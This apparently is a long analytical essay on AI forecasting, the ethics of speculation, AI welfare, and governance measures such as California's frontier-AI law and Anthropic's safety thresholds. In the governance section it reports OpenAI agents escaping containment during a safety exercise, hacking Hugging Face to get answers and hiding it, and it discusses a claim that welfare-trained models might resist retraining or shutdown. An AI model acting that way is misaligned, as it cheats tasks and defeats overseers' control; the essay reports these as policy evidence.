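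Casper and colleagues quote a different objection, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful" because there are no past data with which to calibrate the predictions. Nobody can check a forecast of a unique event against similar past events, but governments still have to decide whether to act. If a measure is worth adopting whenever the probability exceeds 5%, a government that declines to adopt it is behaving as though the probability were lower, whether or not any official has said so.

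Many decisions don't require an exact probability. Suppose reasonable people's estimates range from 2% to 40%, and a measure would avert a harm of 20 units. Its expected benefit is then between 0.4 and 8 units. The measure is worth taking at every probability in the range if its drawbacks total less than 0.4 units, and at none if they total more than 8. The dispute about probability matters only when the drawbacks fall between those figures.

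The harm averted is harder to handle in this way because it may depend on when the system arrives. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely. An early arrival would cause a loss of 1,600, of which a hurried measure averts 0.5%, or 8. A late arrival would cause a loss of 400, of which the measure averts 3.5%, or 14. The average harm averted is therefore 11. The average loss is 1,000 and the average share averted is 2%, as in the first example, so multiplying the averages gives 20 and overstates the value of the measure by about 80%. A measure that costs 1 needs a probability of about 9%, not 5%, to be worth taking.

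Even a perfect forecast would not settle how to measure the loss. If AI killed everyone, one could count only the eight billion people now alive, or also count the people who would have lived later. Adding a trillion future people makes the loss about 125 times as large and lowers the probability needed to justify the expensive measure from 75% to 0.6%. Two governments with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions about a pause because they disagree about what they owe future people.

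## How far ethics should look beyond existing systems

A planner who counts a trillion future people among the losses from an AI disaster is making moral judgements about a world that does not exist. Some philosophers think ethicists should do much less of this, however probable the scenario. They call it speculative ethics, and their objections date from the 2000s, when the exciting new technology was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across. Defenders prefer the term anticipatory ethics, meaning the study of a technology before it arrives in order to shape its design and use.

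Both sides are responding to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is hard.

### When an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) examines arguments that start with a possible technology and end with a consequence that needs attention now. In one of his examples, if doctors could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That conditional is reasonable, but it can turn into the claim that anyone who doubts research into immortality is complicit in murder, although nobody has shown that the research can succeed. This claim leaves out the "if", so people are asked to respond now to a future that is only imagined.

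The same thing can happen with AI. Getting from "If AI takes over AI research in 2027, governments will need inspectors inside AI companies" to "Governments need inspectors inside AI companies" requires further premises about how likely the takeover is, how long it takes to train inspectors and whether they would help. Someone who supplies those premises avoids the mistake Nordmann describes.

His example of looking ahead properly is global warming. People first checked that the trend was real, without assuming any entirely new capability, and then looked for ways to slow it rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

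Nordmann also criticized a 2006 passage on AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider that such machines may exist by then. Nordmann objected that this reverses the burden of proof, much as creationists do when they demand a place in the classroom because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. The objection was fair, since the passage offered no evidence that anyone was close to building such a machine, but it is less fair to forecasters in 2026, who can cite measured trends.

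Nordmann was also sceptical of forecasts based on trends. Between 2002 and 2006, paralysed patients with brain implants went from transmitting 2 bits a minute to transmitting 40, or about five letters. The minutes of one workshop suggested that they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020, although twentyfold growth every four years would have reached that speed by about 2013. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from operating a device by concentrating hard to transmitting thoughts, because a thought has meaning and nobody knew whether science was any closer to finding meanings in a brain. Forecasters who extend METR's time horizons face a similar question, since progress on tasks that a program can check may not lead to good research judgement.

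### Four separate charges

An argument can be guilty of one of Nordmann's charges and innocent of the others, so they are worth taking separately.

Some questions about the far future may be unintelligible. Nordmann doubts that anyone can say what it would mean to enhance a human being as a whole. He finds no standpoint from which to judge, for example, whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. So people discuss single traits, such as living longer or thinking faster, as if a person were a product with adjustable settings. This is a good objection to some questions about AI, such as whether humanity would flourish by merging with a superintelligence. It hardly affects the question whether a company might lose control of its systems, because we can judge that outcome by the interests people have today.

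Speculation may also waste moral attention, which Nordmann calls a scarce resource. Ethicists who spend a year on immortality have less time for other subjects, and so do the officials who read their reports.

He accepts thought experiments but objects when somebody presents one as foresight. Philosophers learn something about knowledge by imagining a demon who deceives all our senses, without coming to believe that the demon exists. Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips shows that a very capable system need not share our values, but it isn't evidence that anybody will build one that doesn't share them.

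The last charge is that ethicists neglect the technology we already have. In 2007 surgeons were implanting electrodes that relieved tremors and severe depression but could also alter a patient's mood. Nordmann thought these deserved the attention that ethicists were giving to mind-reading machines. He made a similar point about new materials, noting that few twentieth-century inventions mattered more than plastics, though hardly anyone finds them visionary.

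### The hype objection

Ethicists can make a technology look more powerful by worrying about it, because their concern suggests that it is important. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical study of its predicted uses.

In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) criticise the claim that AGI could lead to human extinction. Using a test from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they argue that the claim falls short on truth, sincerity and respect for the relevant norms. They also argue that such talk may draw attention and money away from the problems of existing AI and leave its development to serve the economic interests of a few. Before Britain's AI summit in November 2023, 122 organisations made a similar complaint in an open letter, saying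 that industry voices dominated the debate.

The argument that the claim is false is the weakest part. Westerstrand and colleagues think that people who expect AGI treat intelligence as a property of matter, which is like explaining a poem by its ink. That may be true, but the milestones that worry forecasters, such as a Superhuman AI Researcher, concern what a system can do, whether or not a philosopher would call it intelligent.

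Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied the critique of speculative ethics to AI by reading 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Many of the papers moved from present AI to AGI without properly defining AGI, and many calculated probabilities or dates. Almost none discussed the chips, investment and politics that any such system would depend on. Bareis and colleagues think the calculations give the papers unearned authority. They classify the futures these papers describe as "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

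Their review is good evidence about one body of writing, but much AI forecasting appears outside academic journals. Epoch AI counts chips and megawatts, so the complaint about missing material conditions does not apply to it. A badly argued paper can also have a true conclusion. The complaint about numbers is harder to dismiss. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 directly used METR's guess about AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration, which outsiders could not check.

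Seth Lazar replies that conditional projections cannot plausibly feed hype, and that shouting "hype" does not answer demonstrated progress. He is right about the second point, because a claim can be true and also help a company's share price. On the first, he underrates the critics' objection that readers ignore the "if", as many did with *AI 2027*. Writers can make this less likely by stating the probability every time they state the consequence, but they cannot control how headlines present the projection.

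### What defenders of speculation reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the concern about speculation is a distraction. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, which may be an unlikely event if its harm would be severe enough. A rule against speculation, in her view, would leave science without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important projects in ethics. Roache also notes that people judge how likely something is partly by whether they want it and whether it is familiar, so a rule that excluded unlikely scenarios would exclude some for bad reasons.

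Nordmann and Rip conceded part of this a year later, writing that speculation "is part of how ethics works and has to work", but they still asked for less of it. The editors of a book on nanotechnology had suggested that it is better to raise irrelevant concerns than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores what ethicists could have done instead. They also wanted ethicists to check the quality of scientists' promises, and to discuss particular nanotechnologies rather than one all-powerful "nanotechnology".

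By this stage the two sides were closer than they sounded. Roache wanted ethicists to do their most valuable work, and Nordmann and Rip thought speculation seldom qualified. They disagreed about how valuable speculation was, and the right estimate for AI in 2026 may differ from the right one for nanotechnology in 2009.

The main example in *Mind the gap revisited* has since become a test of its advice. Nordmann and Rip thought ethicists were too interested in the privacy problems that would arise if machines could routinely read thoughts. Less than two decades later, *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes using brain recordings from four people to decode, in real time, sentences they only imagined saying. The researchers could also pick up some free-form inner speech while participants counted or recalled sequences, and they demonstrated ways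 to stop a device from decoding private speech by accident.

Ethicists are now debating the details. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* discusses a proposal by Narayan Sankaran and Winston Chiong to distinguish two sources of signals. Signals in the motor cortex accompany a deliberate attempt to speak, so decoding them poses a fairly modest threat to privacy. Signals in the areas that represent meaning are active whether or not a person wants to communicate, and decoding those is much more dangerous. (The inner-speech experiment complicates this, because its signals came from the motor cortex.)

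The speculative ethicists of 2009 had found a real problem, though work with four volunteers is a long way from routine mind-reading. But they could hardly have drawn Sankaran and Chiong's distinction, which depends on neuroscience. This fits the modest defence of speculation in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which argues that it can bring out neglected values, open up new ways to frame an issue and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Speculation can have these benefits even if its early answers are wrong.

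Lazar goes further and rejects the charge of distraction. Whether campaigning on one problem takes attention from another is an empirical question, and future harms may turn out to be worse than present ones, which nobody can discover without studying them. Whether one problem draws attention from another probably depends on whose attention is at stake. A newspaper reader can worry about both biased hiring software and stolen model weights, but a legislature with time for one AI bill this year has to choose, as does a foundation with one grant to award. Critics who want the bill to deal with present harms may be right, but that choice would also take attention away from future harms.

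Lazar's example of successful anticipation is discrimination by machine learning. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would lead to biased decisions, proposed remedies, and campaigned against the worst systems. Lazar credits this work with keeping the harm smaller so far than the research might have led people to fear. He may be right, but we would also see less harm than feared if the early fears had been exaggerated, and this is usually hard to rule out when prevention succeeds.

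### Three proposed limits

If only some speculation is useful, ethicists need a way to identify it. Lazar (2025) proposes limiting how far ahead they look. His technological horizon contains the futures we can reasonably understand from what we know about present AI and institutions. Within it, ethicists ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems entered today's society, without trying to predict how everything will turn out.

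In ethical arguments about future AI, assuming that institutions stay the same matters as much as assuming technology close to what exists. If someone imagines both a new technology and a new society, almost nothing constrains their argument. When a system is purely hypothetical, the only change anyone can make is to stop AI research entirely.

Lazar thinks that anticipation is especially worthwhile under four conditions:

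- Technical progress is rapid.
- The gap between a discovery and its wide use could be short.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People can still influence which outcome they get.

He considers the second condition contentious for AI, because the technology may spread slowly, but thinks AI meets the others. The fourth sets AI apart from medicine or cloning. An ethicist can advise a regulator on whether to permit a drug but cannot adjust its side effects, whereas the developers of an AI agent can change how it behaves.

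Lazar suspects that transformative AI lies within this horizon, even though it would rapidly change nearly every sector of society. He reduces the issue to whether transformative AI will grow out of systems relevantly like today's, and whether the rest of the world will look much as it does now when it arrives. He answers yes to both because he sees a real chance that today's leading companies will build it within a decade. On this view, short timelines make ethical foresight easier, because we can assume that most of today's laws, companies and governments will still be in place in 2028, but we can't assume that for 2060.

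The second answer covers only the world as it is when transformative AI arrives. By definition, such AI would soon change that world, and today's institutions would then be a poor guide. Lazar accepts that ethics about the changed world is riskier and suggests some cautious approaches. One is to criticise the companies' own plans, for instance by asking a company that promises safe superintelligence how voters would keep control of it. Another is to list the assumptions that would fail. For example, political theories assume that people have roughly equal abilities and cannot copy themselves or merge, but software agents might do both.

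*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) instead proposes limiting the kind of question ethicists ask according to a technology's maturity, using the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use. Under this proposal, ethicists should study the promises people make about an immature technology and the meanings they give it, then turn to its effects as it matures.

| Readiness level | Main ethical questions | Quantum example |
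|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Who is making the promises, whose values do they serve, and who will have to live with the result? | Quantum computers |
| 4–6 | The same, and what particular devices might do to people | Some quantum sensors |
| 7–9 | What is the product doing, or about to do, to users and others? | The most advanced quantum sensors |

Ethicists write mostly about the effects of quantum computers and tend to neglect quantum sensors, which are much closer to use. But de Jong allows a possible exception for severe harm. A large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects much of the world's data, and some organisations are already preparing to switch to safer methods although no such computer exists. Harm that severe may justify studying outcomes early, provided that the expectations behind it are realistic and well supported. For AI, this exception could cover most of the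 case for preparing, since people who make that case nearly always cite severe harm. The dispute would then be over which expectations are well supported, which cannot be settled using readiness levels.

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) set standards for what they call "sociotechnical speculative ethics". They admit that the method takes imagination, because the systems often do not exist yet, but it also requires evidence about the technology, how people interact with it, and the society around both. The group included computer scientists, psychologists, economists and philosophers, among others, but they concede that a group of experts will have blind spots and that studies involving the people affected would reveal some of them. Most of the group worked at Google, which sells AI assistants, so they knew the technology well, but their employer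 had an interest in its arrival. Their standards help ethicists speculate well but set no limit on how far ahead they should look.

### An agent that acts for a consumer

An agent that books travel and orders groceries is an easy case for all three approaches, because the technology already exists, as do the shops, banks and consumer laws it has to deal with. Lazar expects such agents to concentrate power further, because a few large platforms already dominate the economy they will work in. A platform that supplies the agent could, for instance, quietly favour its own products.

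Gabriel and colleagues add that even if every agent serves its user faithfully, behaviour that benefits each agent's own user may leave everyone worse off when all agents do it. Suppose each agent reserves tables at three restaurants and cancels two an hour before dinner. Every user gets a choice of restaurants at first, but they are all worse off once the restaurants start to demand deposits.

In 2007 Nordmann's examples of foreshortened arguments included a proposal to change criminal law so that courts could hold machines responsible. Liability has become a practical matter now that agents spend money, but the question is whether the user, the developer or the shop should pay for a mistaken order, and nobody needs to prosecute the agent to settle that. As with brain implants, the early debate had identified the right area, but the most useful question became clear only once the technology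 existed.

### An automated AI researcher

The three approaches give less definite answers about an AI that replaces human researchers. It lies within Lazar's horizon if it is a plausible extension of present agents, but forecasters disagree about whether it is one or still needs a discovery. Its readiness level depends on the scope of the job. Agents that watch training runs for problems are in daily use, but nobody has publicly shown an AI that runs a whole research programme. The standards of Gabriel and colleagues require evidence that outsiders can't get, because an automated researcher would work inside a private company. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic was published with most of its best evidence redacted.

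Nordmann has a simpler test that works better here. He considers an extrapolation reasonable if it supports research that somebody is funding now. OpenAI is already working towards a full automated researcher, so that vision is a fair subject for ethics even for a critic of speculation.

He would first ask why we should accept the promise at all and what problem the system solves, rather than what would happen once it existed. Answering those questions requires no forecast. They are easy to overlook in a debate about dates, because both sides tend to treat the system as something that just happens and forget that a company decided to build it.

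None of this helps with what the automated researcher's successors might invent. Claims about those inventions rest one forecast on another and involve technology and institutions far from any we know. The first automated researcher may fall within the horizon of what ethics should consider, but an economy designed by its fifth-generation descendants is well outside it.

### An AI that might have experiences

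*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or will be agents in a strong enough sense to matter morally, and that AI companies have a responsibility to prepare. It does not claim that any existing AI is conscious. Long, Sebo and colleagues ask companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for evidence of consciousness and agency, and draw up policies for treating them with an appropriate level of concern. They also warn against caring for systems that do not matter morally.

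Bareis and colleagues count papers on AI suffering among the signs of how speculative the field has become. People could certainly forget that these papers depend on whether AI systems can suffer. But a company can keep that uncertainty in view by choosing measures that would be sensible even if such suffering is unlikely.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban, which took effect on 12 November, applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The rule restricts users very little, so even a small chance of preventing real suffering might justify it. That chance depends on whether the models can suffer and whether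 abusive messages would make them suffer, and both are unknown.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), he has also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because, he says, telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. For example, a model that had learned to value its own welfare might resist a developer's attempt to retrain it or switch it off.

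This second argument deserves an answer even from people who think models may be conscious. But it is an argument against a way of training models, whereas Anthropic's ban restricts users. A company could enforce such a ban without teaching its models anything about their welfare, although later models may well learn about the ban from their training text. Developers could also test the claim by training two copies of a model, teaching only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how often each resists shutdown.

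The hype objection applies here as well. A company that suggests its product might have feelings is also advertising how advanced the product is, while a company that sells AI as an ordinary tool has reasons to deny that it feels anything. These motives are not evidence about whether the models have feelings.

The proposed limits work badly in this case because they rely on uncertainty shrinking as a technology matures. A language model with hundreds of millions of users is a mature product, but its success gives us almost no information about whether it has experiences. Under de Jong's scheme, ethicists should be studying outcomes by now, but nobody knows how to observe whether a model has experiences. Lazar's horizon doesn't clearly settle the case either, because the system may already exist while the answer is beyond our understanding. Gabriel and colleagues list sixteen groups of key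 questions about assistants, including whether human-like assistants are bad for their users, but they don't include whether an assistant could itself be harmed.

Ethicists can still ask the questions that de Jong recommends for immature technologies, such as what people mean when they say that a model suffers and who gains if the public believes that it does. They can also judge each measure by the burden it would impose, which would be small for a narrow ban on cruelty and enormous for legal rights.

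### When the horizon moves within a year

Fast progress in AI makes careful ethical work go out of date. Bareis and colleagues searched for their papers on 27 September 2024 and published their review on 28 January 2026. METR estimates that, for models since 2023, the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled every 131 days. At that pace, it grew about thirteenfold between the search and publication. Sixteen months is a normal time for academic work, so the reviewers were not at fault.

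Guidance for companies faces the same problem. Suppose that a committee needs two years to write its recommendations and get developers to follow them, while the length of the tasks that the best agents can handle grows tenfold a year. By the time the guidance takes effect, it has to suit agents that can handle tasks a hundred times as long as today's. If agents can now do a week's work, they will then be able to do about two years' work. An ethicist who considers only modest extensions of present systems would have nothing to say about such agents, but looking far enough ahead to cover them requires the kind of speculation that this limit was supposed to prevent.

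Readiness levels have a similar weakness if outsiders never see the middle ones. A company can develop a model in private and suddenly release it as a product when outsiders have heard only rumours, leaving them no time to ask the intermediate questions.

The technology changes this fast, but courts, hospitals and school systems change slowly, so ethicists can still work out how a clinic would use a much better agent and who would be responsible for its mistakes. Lazar's limits on how far ahead ethics should look are therefore easier to defend for systems that have to spread through society than for a system that an AI company uses on its own research. Inside the company, the technology and the institution around it can both change within months.

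Fast progress also makes waiting more attractive for some questions. Nordmann describes a strategy in which ethicists enter a debate only when a particular issue arises, as they did after scientists raised real questions about the toxicity of nanoparticles. If a vague question about AI becomes concrete within a year, ethicists lose little by waiting. For example, an ethicist who wonders how AI agents should bargain with one another may do better to wait until agents do bargain, and then observe them.

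Waiting to address an ethical question is a poor strategy when the answer would take years to put into practice. For those cases, Lazar suggests the philosophical equivalent of standard operating procedures, which people could write now and adapt at short notice. A procedure for halting an automated researcher could specify who decides, on what evidence and within how many hours. Most of it would be equally useful whether the agent works alone for a week or for two years.

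## Preparations made and proposed, and the forecasts they rest on

Many preparations for advanced AI would be worth making almost whenever it arrives, so people who disagree about the timing can still agree on them. Others make sense only if automated AI research is close or the possible harm is extreme. So far, legislators have mostly passed measures of the first kind.

| Measure | What it assumes about future AI | Position in December 2026 | Cost if advanced AI comes late |
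|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Almost nothing | Laws in California and the European Union | Staff time and paperwork |
| Stronger cyber defence and other resilience | Attackers will keep using AI | Partly under way, with no single programme | Small, since the protection is useful anyway |
| Company safeguards tied to thresholds | Somebody will recognise the warning signs in time | Mostly voluntary; Anthropic declared one threshold met in November | Moderate, since safeguards slow staff down |
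| Slowing or pausing frontier development | Automated research is near, or the harm would be extreme | Proposed | High, since people lose what the delayed systems would have done |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The same, and that early signs of superintelligence are dangerous too | Introduced in Congress, not passed | Very high if it outlaws tools already in use |

### What the laws require

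California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size.

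The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

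Whether these duties apply depends on how much computing power a developer has used and how much money it makes, so no official has to decide whether superintelligence is two years away. Forecasts matter later, when the developer assesses its model, because California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control and killing many people, which has not happened.

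A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it becomes a worse measure of danger as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and its developer would fall below California's threshold. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this problem in a June proposal for regulation that would start with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and perhaps add one based on capabilities later.

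Anthropic's proposal would cover companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test could cover a well-funded company that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones, which is the scenario that worries forecasters most. Such a company would escape California's heavier duties because it would have no revenue.

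If advanced AI takes another thirty years, developers will have spent some money on salaries to comply with these laws and written many reports that nobody read. Incident reports would still have been useful, because serious incidents already happen. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes one in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

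### Resilience

The Hugging Face attack is also a reason to improve cyber defence, regardless of any forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, would build policy around resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They favour measures that help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and encouraging defenders to adopt AI. They would also hire more technical experts into government and protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press.

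Most people with short timelines could support nearly all of that list. They would object, however, to Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal for more competition among developers, including through models with open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure, since a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone at once. This is a good argument if AI remains controllable and spreads slowly. But if a dangerous system is a year away, allowing the release of similar models' weights would be one of the few policy mistakes that a government could never reverse. Among resilience policies, repairing water companies' software therefore depends less on forecasts than deciding who may have the models.

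Resilience measures apply mostly outside the AI companies, so they do little about a research agent that weakens its own developer's safeguards. Governments have so far relied largely on the companies to address that risk.

### Company safety frameworks

A company safety framework lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and states what the company commits to do if a model crosses that threshold. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google have similar frameworks.

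According to Semafor, Anthropic had pledged in its original policy to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 in favour of more flexible responses. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A serious argument for that change is that if the most careful company stops and the others continue, the most capable systems will come from less careful companies. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when competitors are racing, so a company that drops the promise because of a race drops it just when it was meant to apply. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them, and it called the policy a "voluntary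 framework" when announcing the new version (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic has used that right often. It lists versions 3.0 to 3.3 between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes every few months, but it also lets a company move a threshold that its models are about to reach. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic concedes that its models may give such attackers significant help, but says they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but because Anthropic both sets the threshold and tests its models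 against it, outsiders cannot tell whether the change was made to correct the threshold or to avoid reaching it.

California's law limits this freedom only slightly. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under the Act, but it writes that framework itself and can change it as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

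The threshold that matters most to forecasts of imminent AI concerns the speed of Anthropic's own research. According to Cotra's summary of the July policy, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects that its models are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or some other input.

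METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning about automated research before. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of models up to Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this. The tests had saturated, and Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) published the review in May, about three months after the original claim. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, so outside review had some effect despite the delay.

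The next Risk Report, 186 pages long, covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic still called the risk from automated research low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests no longer registered improvement. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

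The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because a measurement of this kind cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, yet the public wording placed the company below its own threshold.

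In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

Anthropic's own position changed within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for the company's public share offering.

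| Date in 2026 | Statement about the threshold |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public Risk Report puts the speed-up below 2 |
| Late September | Anthropic estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed it |
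| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements can both be true. Anthropic explained that it based its determination on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it only requires the company to "observe or expect" the doubling. So the best-known example of a safeguard triggered by evidence was triggered partly by a forecast. That is defensible, because a warning that waits for certainty about a doubling comes too late. But it means that under if–then commitments, whoever decides whether the "if" has come true still has to judge forecasts.

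Even an honest judge would find this threshold hard to apply, and better data would only partly help. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI helped much. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, a measured speed-up of 1.9 becomes 1.6. The policy can also be read as requiring either the whole acceleration or only AI's own contribution to reach two. AI's contribution is smaller, and the AI Futures Project put it at 1.7. Companies have also chosen very different thresholds. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 put its critical threshold for self-improvement at a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, or an agent that outperforms human research scientists.

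A trigger could account for such uncertainty by specifying a probability. Suppose that introducing safeguards too late is four times as bad as introducing them too early. A company would then do better to act once the chance that it has crossed the threshold exceeds 20%. A company that privately thinks it "plausible" that it has crossed would probably have to act, whatever its central estimate.

Anthropic also has an interest in what it finds. It loses time and money if reaching a threshold requires heavier safeguards, so it benefits from finding that a threshold has not yet been reached. Its November declaration went against that interest, which makes it more credible, although investors may also like to hear that a company's research is accelerating. A company can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, which may partly explain why the firmest statement appeared there and not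 in a safety report.

Outside reviewers reduce the problem only as far as the company lets them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an October review of a different part of the August report, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and it redacted nothing. METR had much better access for the November assessment but could not publish most of its best evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's mission, can demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, but The Next Web reported that it had not asked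 for one.

Delay may matter more than bias. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it met. METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months.

Some safeguards also take longer to build than the forecasts allow. In May, Anthropic moved its published target date for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September. It also doubted that isolated networks, which would cut its most sensitive systems off from the outside, were feasible within one or two years. If an automated researcher arrives in 2027, a threshold that first required such a network in November 2026 would leave too little time to build it.

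### Slowing or pausing the frontier

The AI Futures Project has proposed several ways to slow AI development. Its posts from the summer include *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group calls the least bad plan it knows of, and *How to pace the US frontier*, which tentatively proposes domestic regulation. "Pacing" means slowing the most advanced development without necessarily stopping it. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee at the end of September. After the November forecast, the group's ideal became an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The pause would come first to gain time, because governments cannot negotiate and verify a treaty by the middle of 2027.

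Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, went further in November. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Leaders of AI companies conditionally support slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's prospectus is less supportive of slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it to mean that Anthropic will host outside evaluators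 inside the company but will not slow down alone. Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

These positions are consistent if every company prefers a joint slowdown to a race, but prefers a race to falling behind. In that case no company will stop first, and each needs a way to verify that the others have stopped. A company would also state these positions if it did not want a slowdown and was confident that the condition would never be met. Supporting a specific law, with inspectors and penalties, would be better evidence of sincerity than repeating the position in interviews.

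An enforced slowdown faces objections that have little to do with timelines. Rivals abroad might ignore it. Chip makers would also keep producing chips, so if the computing power available for AI grew 2.5-fold a year, there would be about six times as much after a two-year pause, and very fast progress might follow. Restricting hardware would address this growth, and data centres are hard to hide. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centres. But that would also restrict ordinary uses of AI, and it would not affect the chips already running, which are the ones that would train an automated researcher in 2027.

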